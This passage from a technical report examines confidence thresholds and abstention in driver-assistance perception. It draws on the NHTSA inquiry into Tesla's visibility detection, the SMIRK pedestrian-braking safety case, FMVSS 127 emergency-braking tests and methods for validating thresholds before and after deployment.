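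A second test supports Ortiz better. The model received six images from only the first half of each video, so some questions became impossible to answer properly. In this test, Ortiz measured confidence from the model's output probabilities. Accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but average confidence fell only from 87.1% to 86.1%, so the model's overconfidence nearly doubled. Heavily compressing the images hardly changed the error rate. Losing the decisive moment apparently matters most, and the remaining images can look perfectly clear. A car has the same problem when a lorry hides a sign or glare hides the vehicle ahead.

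Monitoring the inputs for changes only partly solves this problem. Fisch and colleagues point out that accuracy can fall without a shift in the inputs, and that a shift doesn't always lower accuracy. CLIP's false alarms on new routes are an example of the latter.

### Tesla's visibility inquiry

Tesla's Full Self-Driving has relied only on cameras since the company began phasing out radar in mid-2021. At that time Tesla added a degradation detection system, which is meant to detect when conditions such as glare, fog or dust impair the cameras and then warn the driver. This is in effect an abstention rule for the whole function, with a warning as its default action. The American inquiry into the system concerns whether it failed to abstain when the cameras were impaired.

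NHTSA has identified nine crashes involving Tesla's FSD, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the system either did not detect the impaired visibility or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. In many of them, the system also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026) adds that the agency was examining six more crashes for a connection.

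Tesla started work on an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also suspects that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling led to under-reporting.

Two faults could explain late or missing warnings. The detector's score may not respond to some kinds of glare or dust, in which case no threshold would help. Or the score may respond but the warning threshold may be too high, perhaps to avoid annoying drivers with false warnings. The public evidence does not show which fault occurred, and nine crashes are weak evidence of how often the system warned drivers in time.

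NHTSA has asked Tesla for the figures that could settle it. *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter dated 2 July 2026, demands the "decision threshold on the confidence value that triggers the alert". For two versions of the visibility failsafe, NHTSA also asks for the cut-off, the numbers of correct detections, false detections and misses, and the number of examples with fog, glare and airborne dust in the training and test data. It asks whether updates meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility led to more missed detections. It also requests monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would make it possible to turn crash counts into rates.

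It also mentions that a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA wants to know why. A system can abstain at the right moment and still fail if the driver does not notice the warning.

Tesla's reply was due on 12 August 2026. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still described the inquiry as under way. The article covers a crash in California in which a Tesla hit a parked patrol car. The Tesla's driver reportedly said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on. Investigators had not confirmed that the system was active or that visibility played any part. If his account is right, even a timely visual alert might not have helped him.

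### A separate threshold for each condition

To fix the problem on wet nights, the developer can set a separate threshold using only wet-night data. The main difficulty is collecting enough data. Suppose a team divides its conditions into eight groups and wants 95% confidence that the error rates in all eight are at most 1%. Each group then needs 505 independent answers without an error. If one answer in 20 comes from a wet night, collecting that many wet-night answers in ordinary driving takes about 10,000 answers in total. The car also has to recognize which group the current conditions belong to, for instance from its rain sensor and the time of day.

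Salem and colleagues arrange the groups in a tree, with all inputs at the top and the narrowest groups at the bottom. A car's system might divide all signs into those seen by day and those seen at night, then divide the night group into wet and dry conditions. The system tries the threshold of the narrowest group first. If that group has too little data to set a threshold, or if the answer fails that threshold, the system moves up a level and tries again.

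On one of Salem and colleagues' two question sets, this method kept two of the three language models within the limit in all 500 trials, but coverage was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with a single threshold. On the other set, the same two models either abstained on everything or failed to keep every group within the limit. When the questions were grouped without regard to difficulty, the method exceeded the limit in 11% of trials, about as often as a single threshold did. Grouping by weather may therefore achieve little if the real difficulty is something else, such as reflections on worn signs.

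For a car, it would be safer not to move up to the next level after a rejection, because an answer that fails the wet-night threshold could still pass at the level above, where the guarantee covers an average over several groups. The proof also seems to have a gap, because it divides the permitted failure probability among the groups but not among the 100 candidate thresholds for each group. Testing the thresholds in a fixed order would solve this with little downside.

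### Reweighting the calibration data

If the wet-night readings are reliable but too rare in the calibration set, the developer can give them more weight. Suppose they make up 5% of the answers in the calibration set and 30% in the region where the car will drive. Each wet-night answer then gets a weight of 30/5 = 6, and each of the others gets a weight of 70/95 ≈ 0.74. The weighted error rate at a threshold of 0.95 is 3.5%, so the developer knows in advance that this threshold is too loose for the region.

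Reweighting needs no new labels, but it makes the estimate less precise. The usual formula for the effective number of samples is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of answer $i$. For the 20,000 answers in the example, it gives about 8,600, because the result now depends heavily on only 1,000 of them.

The developer also has to know the new mix of conditions. Fisch and colleagues note that corrections of this kind rely on some knowledge of the new conditions, or on assumptions about them. In the example, weather records might provide that knowledge. Reweighting would not help with a new kind of sign, because the calibration set has no examples of it to weight. The method also fails with a new camera, because the same scene then gets a different score.

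### Thresholds that adapt on the road

An adaptive threshold becomes stricter after an error and slightly looser after every other decision. Let $e_t$ be 1 if the system gave a wrong answer at decision $t$, and 0 if it was right or abstained. With a target error rate $\alpha$ and a step size $\gamma$, a simple rule is

$$\tau_{t+1} = \tau_t + \gamma\,(e_t - \alpha)$$

Adding up the changes over $T$ decisions gives

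$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t = \alpha + \frac{\tau_{T+1} - \tau_1}{\gamma\, T}$$

The threshold cannot climb much above 1, because above 1 the system accepts nothing and so makes no errors. Any excess of the error rate over $\alpha$ therefore shrinks toward zero as the number of decisions $T$ grows. With $\alpha$ = 1%, $\gamma$ = 0.005 and a starting threshold of 0.95, the error rate is at most 2.1% over the first 1,000 decisions and 1.1% over the first 10,000. These limits hold in any weather because they don't require the data to be exchangeable.

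The guarantee applies only to a long-run average, so the rule can loosen the threshold just before conditions get worse. Each decision without an error lowers the threshold by 0.00005. After 1,000 easy readings on a clear motorway, it can have fallen from 0.95 to 0.90 as the car enters a fog bank. Long periods of abstention also lower it. The developer can set a floor, such as 0.95, without affecting the upper limit on errors, because a floor can only make the threshold stricter. But the threshold then sits at the floor most of the time, and the car can tighten it only after making errors in the fog.

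The rule also depends on finding out which answers were wrong. For speed limits, a car could compare its reading with later signs or a map. But for emergency braking, drivers override false activations and rarely notice missed detections. A threshold adjusted only from these overrides would keep rising until the car hardly ever braked.

### Withdrawing from difficult conditions

A carmaker can also exclude wet nights from the function's operational design domain. In the invented test, this lowers selective risk from 1.0% to 0.5% and coverage from 80% to 76%. Raising the threshold to 0.99 in all conditions gives the same risk but reduces coverage to 60%. When errors are concentrated in a condition that the car can recognize, excluding that condition loses much less coverage than raising the threshold everywhere.

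However, the car needs a reliable way to recognize the condition, and that ability is in dispute in the Tesla inquiry. If the detector misses a fifth of the wet-night answers, selective risk is still only 0.6%, but the car is driving in conditions where a tenth of its answers are wrong, without having warned the driver. Withdrawal also requires enough time to hand control to the driver, and low sun at the end of a tunnel may leave only a second or two.

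A driverless taxi company that withdraws its cars in rain has to suspend its service, because rain falls on the whole city at once. The entire fleet would have to find somewhere to park, much as Waymo's did in the San Francisco power cut, and this would happen when passengers tend to want taxis most.

### Approving a threshold that changes

An adaptive threshold is harder to approve than a fixed one. Two cars with identical software can respond differently to the same pedestrian because one drove through rain that morning. A test that a car passes in June is weaker evidence of how the same car will behave in December, and crash investigators would need to know the threshold at the moment of impact. The July letter to Tesla asks for the date of every adjustment to the failsafes' thresholds and the reason for it. A company can supply this for a few software updates, but not for thousands of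 small changes in every car.

A fixed threshold does not guarantee a fixed error rate, because coverage and selective risk change with the weather and the camera. A regulator who approves a threshold of 0.95 on the basis of a summer test can easily check that it is still 0.95 in November, but knows little about the error rate then.

A table of fixed thresholds is probably the best compromise for most functions. The car chooses a row based on conditions it can measure, such as rain and darkness, and withdraws if no row applies. Regulators can examine every row beforehand, and a log of the chosen row is enough to reconstruct what the car did. Cars on the road can still collect evidence for a better table, which the carmaker releases as an ordinary update.

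Adjusting the threshold during driving is easier to defend for a function with a harmless default, such as a speed-limit display. If the rule can only make the threshold stricter than the approved value, the worst result is that the display sometimes shows no speed limit. In emergency braking, either a stricter or a looser threshold can cause harm.

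## Validating thresholds before deployment

A regulator can check a table of fixed thresholds line by line, but should approve them only if the carmaker has tested them on data not used to choose them. The order of the tests matters, because a change at an early step usually invalidates the results of the later ones.

### The order of the steps

| Step | What it can reveal | What requires a repeat |
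|---|---|---|
| Fix the risk tolerance and the lowest acceptable coverage | Limits that conflict with each other | A new function, default action or operational design domain |
| Freeze the model and the software around it | Differences between the tested version and the one for sale | Retraining, a new camera, a new filter |
| Choose the threshold on the calibration set | That no threshold meets both limits | Any change to the frozen software |
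| Test once on sequestered data | A threshold that passed by luck | A failed test, which also uses up the data |
| Test subgroups | A bad group inside a good average | A new group, such as a new country |
| Test the whole vehicle function | Braking that starts too late or not at all | Changes to brakes, filters or warnings |
| Run the software without control of the vehicle | False activations per hour on real roads | Any change to when it would act |
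| Monitor it in use | New objects, changed conditions, drivers' reactions | Never finished |

Without a minimum coverage, a team could pass almost any test of selective risk by abstaining more. Suppose the sign reader's team fixes a risk tolerance of 2% and a minimum coverage of 75%, then chooses a threshold of 0.95. If that threshold fails a later test, the team has to improve the reader. It can't raise the threshold to 0.99, because the reader would then answer on only 60% of signs.

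Sequestered data is data that the developers never see. Suppose it consists of 1,000 signs and the reader answers on 800 of them. The reader passes if the exact binomial upper bound on its selective risk is at most 2%, which allows up to nine wrong answers. A reader whose true selective risk is 2% passes about 4% of the time, which is roughly what the team intended. But a reader with a true risk of 1%, half the limit, fails about 28% of the time because it makes ten or more errors.

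If the team adjusts something after such a failure and reruns the test on the same data, that data is no longer unseen. Even with fresh data each time, three attempts would give the bad reader a 12% chance of passing. A larger test set works better than retries, because with 4,000 signs the good reader would almost never fail.

### Hazards and limits in the SMIRK safety case

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) went through most of these steps for SMIRK, the pedestrian-braking prototype whose autoencoder was discussed earlier. They published the software, the data and a complete safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and they warn against ever using it in a real vehicle.

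SMIRK acts when the radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds. The YOLOv5 detector then looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, the autoencoder checks whether the image resembles the training data, and simple rules check for implausible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes both checks, the car brakes with full force. The operational design domain is deliberately limited to a single-lane country road on a clear day, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

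The project partners first held a workshop, which identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which they rated as very severe but highly controllable, because the driver can still brake. It might also brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which they rated as severe and barely controllable, because the driver would have no chance to counteract it. American Tesla drivers overrode unexpected slowing with the accelerator, but SMIRK brakes much harder.

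The top requirement is that SMIRK brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Borg and colleagues turned this into testable limits. The main ones are at least 93% true positives within 80 metres, at most 7% misses within 50 metres, and at most 0.1% false positives per image within 80 metres. They also require that in 99% of all sequences of five images, SMIRK misses the pedestrian at most once, since one missed image in five does little harm at ten images a second.

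The 93% is an example figure from AMLAS, a University of York framework for machine learning safety cases, and earlier research inspired the limits on misses and false positives. None of these numbers comes from the hazard workshop. That is reasonable for a demonstration, but a carmaker would have to derive its own numbers from a tolerated rate of harm.

### Choosing SMIRK's two thresholds

Borg and colleagues divided the simulator's eight human figures and five simple shapes among three datasets, so that no figure or shape appeared in more than one.

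| Dataset | Pedestrians | Other objects |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Casual man, business casual woman, business man | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Casual woman, business casual man | Sphere, cone |
| Independent verification | Business woman, child, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

About a fifth of the development images were kept out of training and used to set the detector's confidence threshold. Images from the same video were kept together so that near-duplicates would not appear in both the training and held-out sets. A threshold of 0.448 gave 0.1% false positives per image.

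On the internal test data, the false-positive rate was 0.42%, four times the limit. The detector had learned to distinguish cylinders from pedestrians, but it mistook many cones and some spheres for pedestrians. This rate understates the problem, because about 96% of the images contained a pedestrian within 80 metres. Only about 4,100 images had no pedestrian in that range, and the detector reported one in 431 of them, or more than one in ten. A false-positive rate per image therefore depends on how many test images have no pedestrian in range.

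The autoencoder's threshold was a reconstruction error of 0.004, at which it rejected about as many development images as there were images of cylinders in the set. Borg and colleagues first gave it the whole camera image, but the road and sky obscured the difference between a cone and a person. It worked better when given only the contents of the detector's bounding box, stretched to the proportions of an average pedestrian.

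At close range, the autoencoder could not separate cylinders from pedestrians, probably because most training images showed people further away. Borg and colleagues compared switching it off below 10, 20 and 30 metres. It was more accurate at the longer distances, but a 30-metre cut-off would have left the car without this check for longer, so they chose 10 metres. At 70 km/h, a car covers the last 10 metres in half a second, and the decision to brake normally comes well before that. Below 9 km/h, an object four seconds away is already closer than 10 metres, so the autoencoder is never used.

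With the autoencoder, false positives on the internal test data fell to 0.012% and misses barely rose. The autoencoder removed every false positive caused by a cone or sphere. The 13 that remained were detections of real pedestrians whose predicted boxes overlapped the correct ones by less than half, so braking for them would have been right.

### The construction worker

Engineers from a company that had not helped develop the model then ran the independent verification. The table shows the results before and after adding the autoencoder.

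| | Limit | Internal test | Independent verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.0% → 95.9% | 96.1% → 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.28% → 0.31% | 0.18% → 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.42% → 0.012% | 0.21% → 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | at most 1% | 0.21% → 0.24% | 0.13% → 2.3% |

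(The true-positive rate is a share of all images, including those without a pedestrian, so even a perfect detector would have scored only about 96%.)

Borg and colleagues concluded that SMIRK met every requirement, but the last row contradicts this. The requirement allows two or more misses in 1% of sequences, while their results apply a limit of 3%. The paper does not explain the difference, which may be a mistake. With the autoencoder switched on, 2.3% of sequences had two or more misses, so SMIRK fails under the 1% limit and passes under the 3% limit. This is why a tolerance should be fixed before anyone sees the results.

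The autoencoder's tradeoff was also much worse on the new verification data, where it removed 307 false positives but added 2,762 misses, about nine for each false positive removed. On the internal test data, it had removed 431 false positives and added 20 misses. About half of the original false positives in the verification data were loosely drawn boxes around children, so braking for them would not have been ghost braking.

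Nearly all the extra misses involved the construction worker, the only man in the verification data. Borg and colleagues split the results by sex and age, and misses of men rose from 54 to 2,600, while misses of women rose from 74 to 87. Nobody in the training images wore work clothes, so the autoencoder, which was designed to reject unfamiliar objects, probably rejected him.

SMIRK's developers checked the limits separately for children, whom they considered the most difficult group, and found 0.8% misses within 50 metres. They do not give the rate for the worker, but it can be estimated from their counts. All 2,762 extra misses occurred within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were images of the worker. Each of the three pedestrian figures appears in about 30,000 images at that range, so SMIRK missed the worker in 8% to 9% of them. This is above the 7% limit that SMIRK meets comfortably on average,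 which is a concern because these people work on the road.

Once the autoencoder rejects an object, SMIRK also keeps that object rejected. This rule made sense for cones, but if the autoencoder rejects the first image of the worker, the car will not brake for him in response to any later image.

### Testing SMIRK as a whole

To test the whole system, Borg and colleagues varied the pedestrian's appearance, speed, direction, starting point and distance, along with the car's speed, which gives 2,430 combinations. They selected 25 that together cover every pair of values at least once, such as a child and a fast car. They selected 13 scenarios for the simple shapes in the same way. They also repeated the scenarios with random changes of up to 10% in the numerical values.

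SMIRK started braking at the first possible moment in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and never braked for a shape. The car still hit the pedestrian in two of the scenarios. In one, a person 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and braking barely slowed the car before impact. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 metres ahead, and the car slowed from 11 to 3 metres per second. Both count as passes because the requirement covers only the timing of braking.

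The construction worker appeared in four of the 25 scenarios, and SMIRK braked for him each time, including in the four randomized repeats. If it failed in 9% of such encounters, it would still pass all eight tests nearly half the time, so the system test was too small to reliably reveal the weakness found in the image-level test. However, only the system test could show that a correct detection may come too late to help.

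The tests with simple shapes support even less. The internal test used two shapes in 20 runs each. If we count runs instead of images, 40 runs without a false activation establish a false activation rate below about 7%, and only for cones and spheres crossing an empty road at one speed and a right angle. Cones don't look much like people, and a real road has harder cases, such as a dog, a bicycle leaning on a fence, a statue or a life-sized poster of a footballer. The autoencoder might reconstruct a statue well, since it resembles a pedestrian, and accept it. Borg and colleagues point out that almost nothing varied between their scenes except the clouds, and that all the shapes had the same simplified radar signature.

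### What the safety standards leave open

SMIRK's safety case combines AMLAS with ISO 21448. The older standard ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken. A braking threshold that is too high falls under ISO 21448, because the car misses pedestrians while working as designed.

Under ISO 21448, the developer lists the ways the function could cause harm and the conditions that could trigger them, such as low sun. If the risk is too high, the developer changes the function and starts again. The developer then verifies the function by testing it in the known hazardous scenarios, and validates it by searching for unknown ones and estimating how likely the car is to meet more of them. The remaining risk has to be small enough to accept.

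The standard's aim is the "absence of unreasonable risk", but it does not define this as an error rate. Borg and colleagues note that the developer decides how to collect the evidence and must argue that it is sufficient. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this approach to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case. Neither sets a confidence threshold or a maximum miss rate for all cars.

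This is defensible, since the right number depends on the function, the driver and the default action. An assessor therefore has to ask where each limit came from. SMIRK's limits were far looser than its detector needed, which allowed misses within 50 metres to rise seventeenfold without the average breaching its limit.

### Tests for both kinds of error in FMVSS 127

The American standard FMVSS 127, by contrast, requires automatic emergency braking on all new cars and light trucks and sets fixed tests for it. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, the final rule of May 2024, estimates that the standard will save at least 362 lives and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries a year. Some of the pedestrian tests are run in darkness, when 77% of pedestrian deaths occur.

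The NHTSA (2024) standard does not mention thresholds or specify when the brakes must engage, so a carmaker can use any threshold as long as the car stops in time. In the track tests, at speeds of up to 100 km/h, the car must not touch the vehicle or pedestrian dummy ahead. The two collisions that counted as passes for SMIRK would therefore be failures in these tests. The standard also requires the system to work beyond the tested speeds, from 10 to 145 km/h for vehicles ahead and from 10 to 73 km/h for pedestrians.

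Two tests, named in the Department of Transportation's 2023 proposal, cover false activations. In the steel trench plate test, the car drives over a metal plate of the kind that covers holes at roadworks. The plate reflects radar strongly. In the pass-through test, the car drives between two parked vehicles. The rule limits how much extra deceleration the system may cause.

These tests catch a system that consistently brakes for metal plates or parked cars, but they cannot measure how often a car brakes for no reason in ordinary traffic. If a car has one false activation per 1,000 hours, a one-minute test would detect the fault about once in 60,000 attempts, unless the test happened to include its cause. NHTSA also considered accepting documentation of the development process, or stored data, in place of the two tests. Stored data from cars in use would provide better evidence about a rare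 fault than either track test.

FMVSS 127 also requires a form of abstention. If a blocked sensor, another malfunction or the system's own adjustment lowers performance below the standard, the car must detect this and light a warning lamp. Carmakers may not fit a switch whose only purpose is to turn the automatic braking off, even if drivers find the braking annoying.

### One run or seven

Carmakers asked NHTSA to let a car pass if it avoids contact in, for example, five of seven runs. The agency refused. The difference is large for a system with some chance variation, as this calculation for independent runs shows:

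| Runs in which the car really avoids contact | Passes a single run | Passes five of seven |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 65% |
| 95% | 95% | 99.6% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A single run hardly distinguishes a system that avoids contact in 95% of runs from one that does so in 99.9%. But the standard has many scenarios and speeds, and doesn't limit the number of tests. If a car has to complete 50 runs without contact, the 95% system passes only 8% of the time and the 99.9% system passes 95% of the time. If a car only had to pass five of seven runs in each scenario, the 95% system would pass most of the time. UN Regulation No. 152, which the European Union applies to emergency braking in cars and vans, is more lenient than the standard because it allows testers to repeat a failed run, though it caps the total share of failures.

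A strict no-contact rule affects the threshold because a carmaker needs a safety margin to be sure of stopping every time. The car therefore has to brake earlier, when it is less certain that the hazard is real. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers, pointed to NHTSA's own research, in which the moment of braking varied by at least 0.15 seconds. At 100 km/h, a car travels 4.2 metres in that time. NHTSA replied that carmakers control how much their cars vary.

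John Bozzella, who heads the Alliance, has warned that cars built to this standard would brake unpredictably, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. He speaks for companies that are suing to block the rule, but the standard does give manufacturers a reason to lower the threshold for braking, since many demanding collision tests favor a lower threshold and only two tests favor a higher one. The amount of false braking that would result has to be measured, and better sensors could reduce both false and missed braking.

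Tests of speed-limit displays can instead favor a lower threshold. The European Union's rules on speed-limit assistance include a drive on public roads to check how often the displayed limit is right. If a blank display counts as not right, both abstentions and errors lower the score. The sign reader shows the right limit for 950 of 1,000 signs without a threshold, but only 792 with a threshold of 0.95.

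### The proposed delay to 2031

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying its automatic emergency braking standard, with a 60-day period for comments. The proposal would move the deadline from September 2029 to September 2031 for large carmakers and from September 2030 to September 2032 for small ones, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. The 2029 deadline stands until the agency adopts the change, although that title and Land Line's *NHTSA* present the extension as settled. The carmakers' lawsuit has been on hold since February 2025, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026).

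NHTSA now says that the technology has progressed more slowly than expected. In 2024 it cited tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety at 70 km/h, in which the share of cars that avoided a stationary vehicle in every run rose from 10% to 56% between two model years. It also pointed to a cheaper-than-average car that could avoid contact in every scenario, although the Alliance noted that the car did not avoid contact in every run of the hardest scenario. But in preliminary tests, cars of model year 2025 had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light.

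Safety groups object that the delay puts road users at risk. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes a statement that it is odd to delay this technology while speeding up approval of autonomous vehicles, which depend on it. Figures for false braking would strengthen the case for waiting. The agency is asking the public for these figures and for data on the dangers of unexpected braking, which suggests that it does not have enough data to judge where the two risks balance.

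### Track, simulation and road mileage as evidence

A track test uses real brakes, cameras and radar, so it can reveal a delay that a simulator leaves out. But a team can stage only a limited number of runs, using dummies in places it has prepared. Simulation allows millions of runs and can repeat a scene such as a child behind a parked van at dusk as often as needed, but it includes only what someone has built into it.

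Road testing covers the right mix of conditions, including unexpected ones, but rare failures take too long to appear. The illustrative limit on harmful false braking requires 30 million hours of driving, which would take a thousand test cars about ten years at eight hours a day. The software would change many times in that period, and hours driven with old versions might not count.

Developers can combine the three. Road data shows how often each situation occurs, while simulation and track tests show how often the system fails in it. If situation $i$ occurs $\lambda_i$ times an hour and the system fails in a share $q_i$ of these cases, the number of failures per hour is

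$$F = \sum_i \lambda_i\, q_i$$

The invented figures below assume one real hazard in 1,000 hours, as in the earlier risk budget.

| Hazard | Times per million hours | Share missed | Misses per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian by day | 600 | 0.5% | 3 |
| Pedestrian by night | 300 | 4% | 12 |
| Road worker | 100 | 9% | 9 |
| Total | 1,000 | 2.4% | 24 |

The system misses 2.4% of hazards, slightly above the 2% limit. Road workers are a tenth of the hazards but more than a third of the misses, so adding photographs of people in work clothes to the training data may be the cheapest improvement. The calculation leaves out any situation that isn't on the list. Road mileage is the main protection against this, since test drivers and recordings turn up situations that nobody thought of.

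### Running the software without control

A carmaker can test new software in cars that people drive as usual by having it record what it would have done, without giving it access to the brakes. Engineers often call this shadow mode. It puts nobody at extra risk and measures the rate of false activations on ordinary roads, which test tracks and simulators cannot measure.

If one false activation in 1,000 does harm, as assumed in the risk budget, a limit of one harmful case in 10 million hours corresponds to one false activation in 10,000 hours. About 30,000 hours without a false activation would show with 95% confidence that the system meets this limit. A thousand customers who each drive an hour a day would accumulate those hours in a month. The trial can be this short only because of the assumption that one in 1,000 false activations is harmful, which the trial cannot check because the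 car never brakes during it.

Missed detections take longer to validate. With one real hazard in 1,000 hours, the same month contains about 30 hazards, so collecting the 149 that the 2% limit requires takes about five months of driving. Somebody also has to find the hazards in the recordings. Sudden braking by the driver can help locate them, but not in cases where the driver also failed to react.

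The driver's reactions cause another difficulty. An attentive driver slows early for a pedestrian, which prevents the emergency that would have tested the system. If the software has not responded by then, engineers don't know whether it would have braked a second later. They can estimate this by simulating the rest of the encounter without the driver's braking, but this means relying on the simulator again.

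The customers should also drive in different places and seasons, because a thousand summer commutes over the same bridge are far from independent.

### Repeating the tests after an update

Once cars are on the road, most updates change perception somehow. Changing only the threshold leaves the scores as they were, so the team can recalculate every earlier result. If those results led to the change, however, the team needs fresh sequestered data. Retraining changes the scores, so the team has to set the threshold again on the calibration set, even if the new model is more accurate.

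A team can compare two versions with much less data than it needs to test one from scratch if it runs both on the same recorded drives. Suppose they agree on all but 60 of 100,000 answers, and the new version is wrong in 40 of those cases and the old one in 20. The overall error rates differ by only 0.02 percentage points. But if the versions were equally good, a split at least this bad for the new one would occur less than 1% of the time, provided that the 60 cases come from separate encounters. The team should find out what the 40 errors have in common before releasing the new version.

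Recorded drives can't fully test an update that changes how the car moves. If the new version would have braked earlier, the car would have been in a different position a moment later, and the recording does not contain the view from there. This hardly matters for speed-limit signs, but for braking the team has to repeat the simulations and at least some of the track tests.

The carmaker also has to decide in advance which observations would make it withdraw a threshold, such as a change in coverage of more than five percentage points in any region or a second false activation at the same place. UN Regulation No. 171, which covers systems that help with steering and speed while the driver stays responsible, requires manufacturers to monitor their systems in use and report on safety. To find missed detections, the carmaker needs recordings of hard braking and crashes in which the software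 did nothing.
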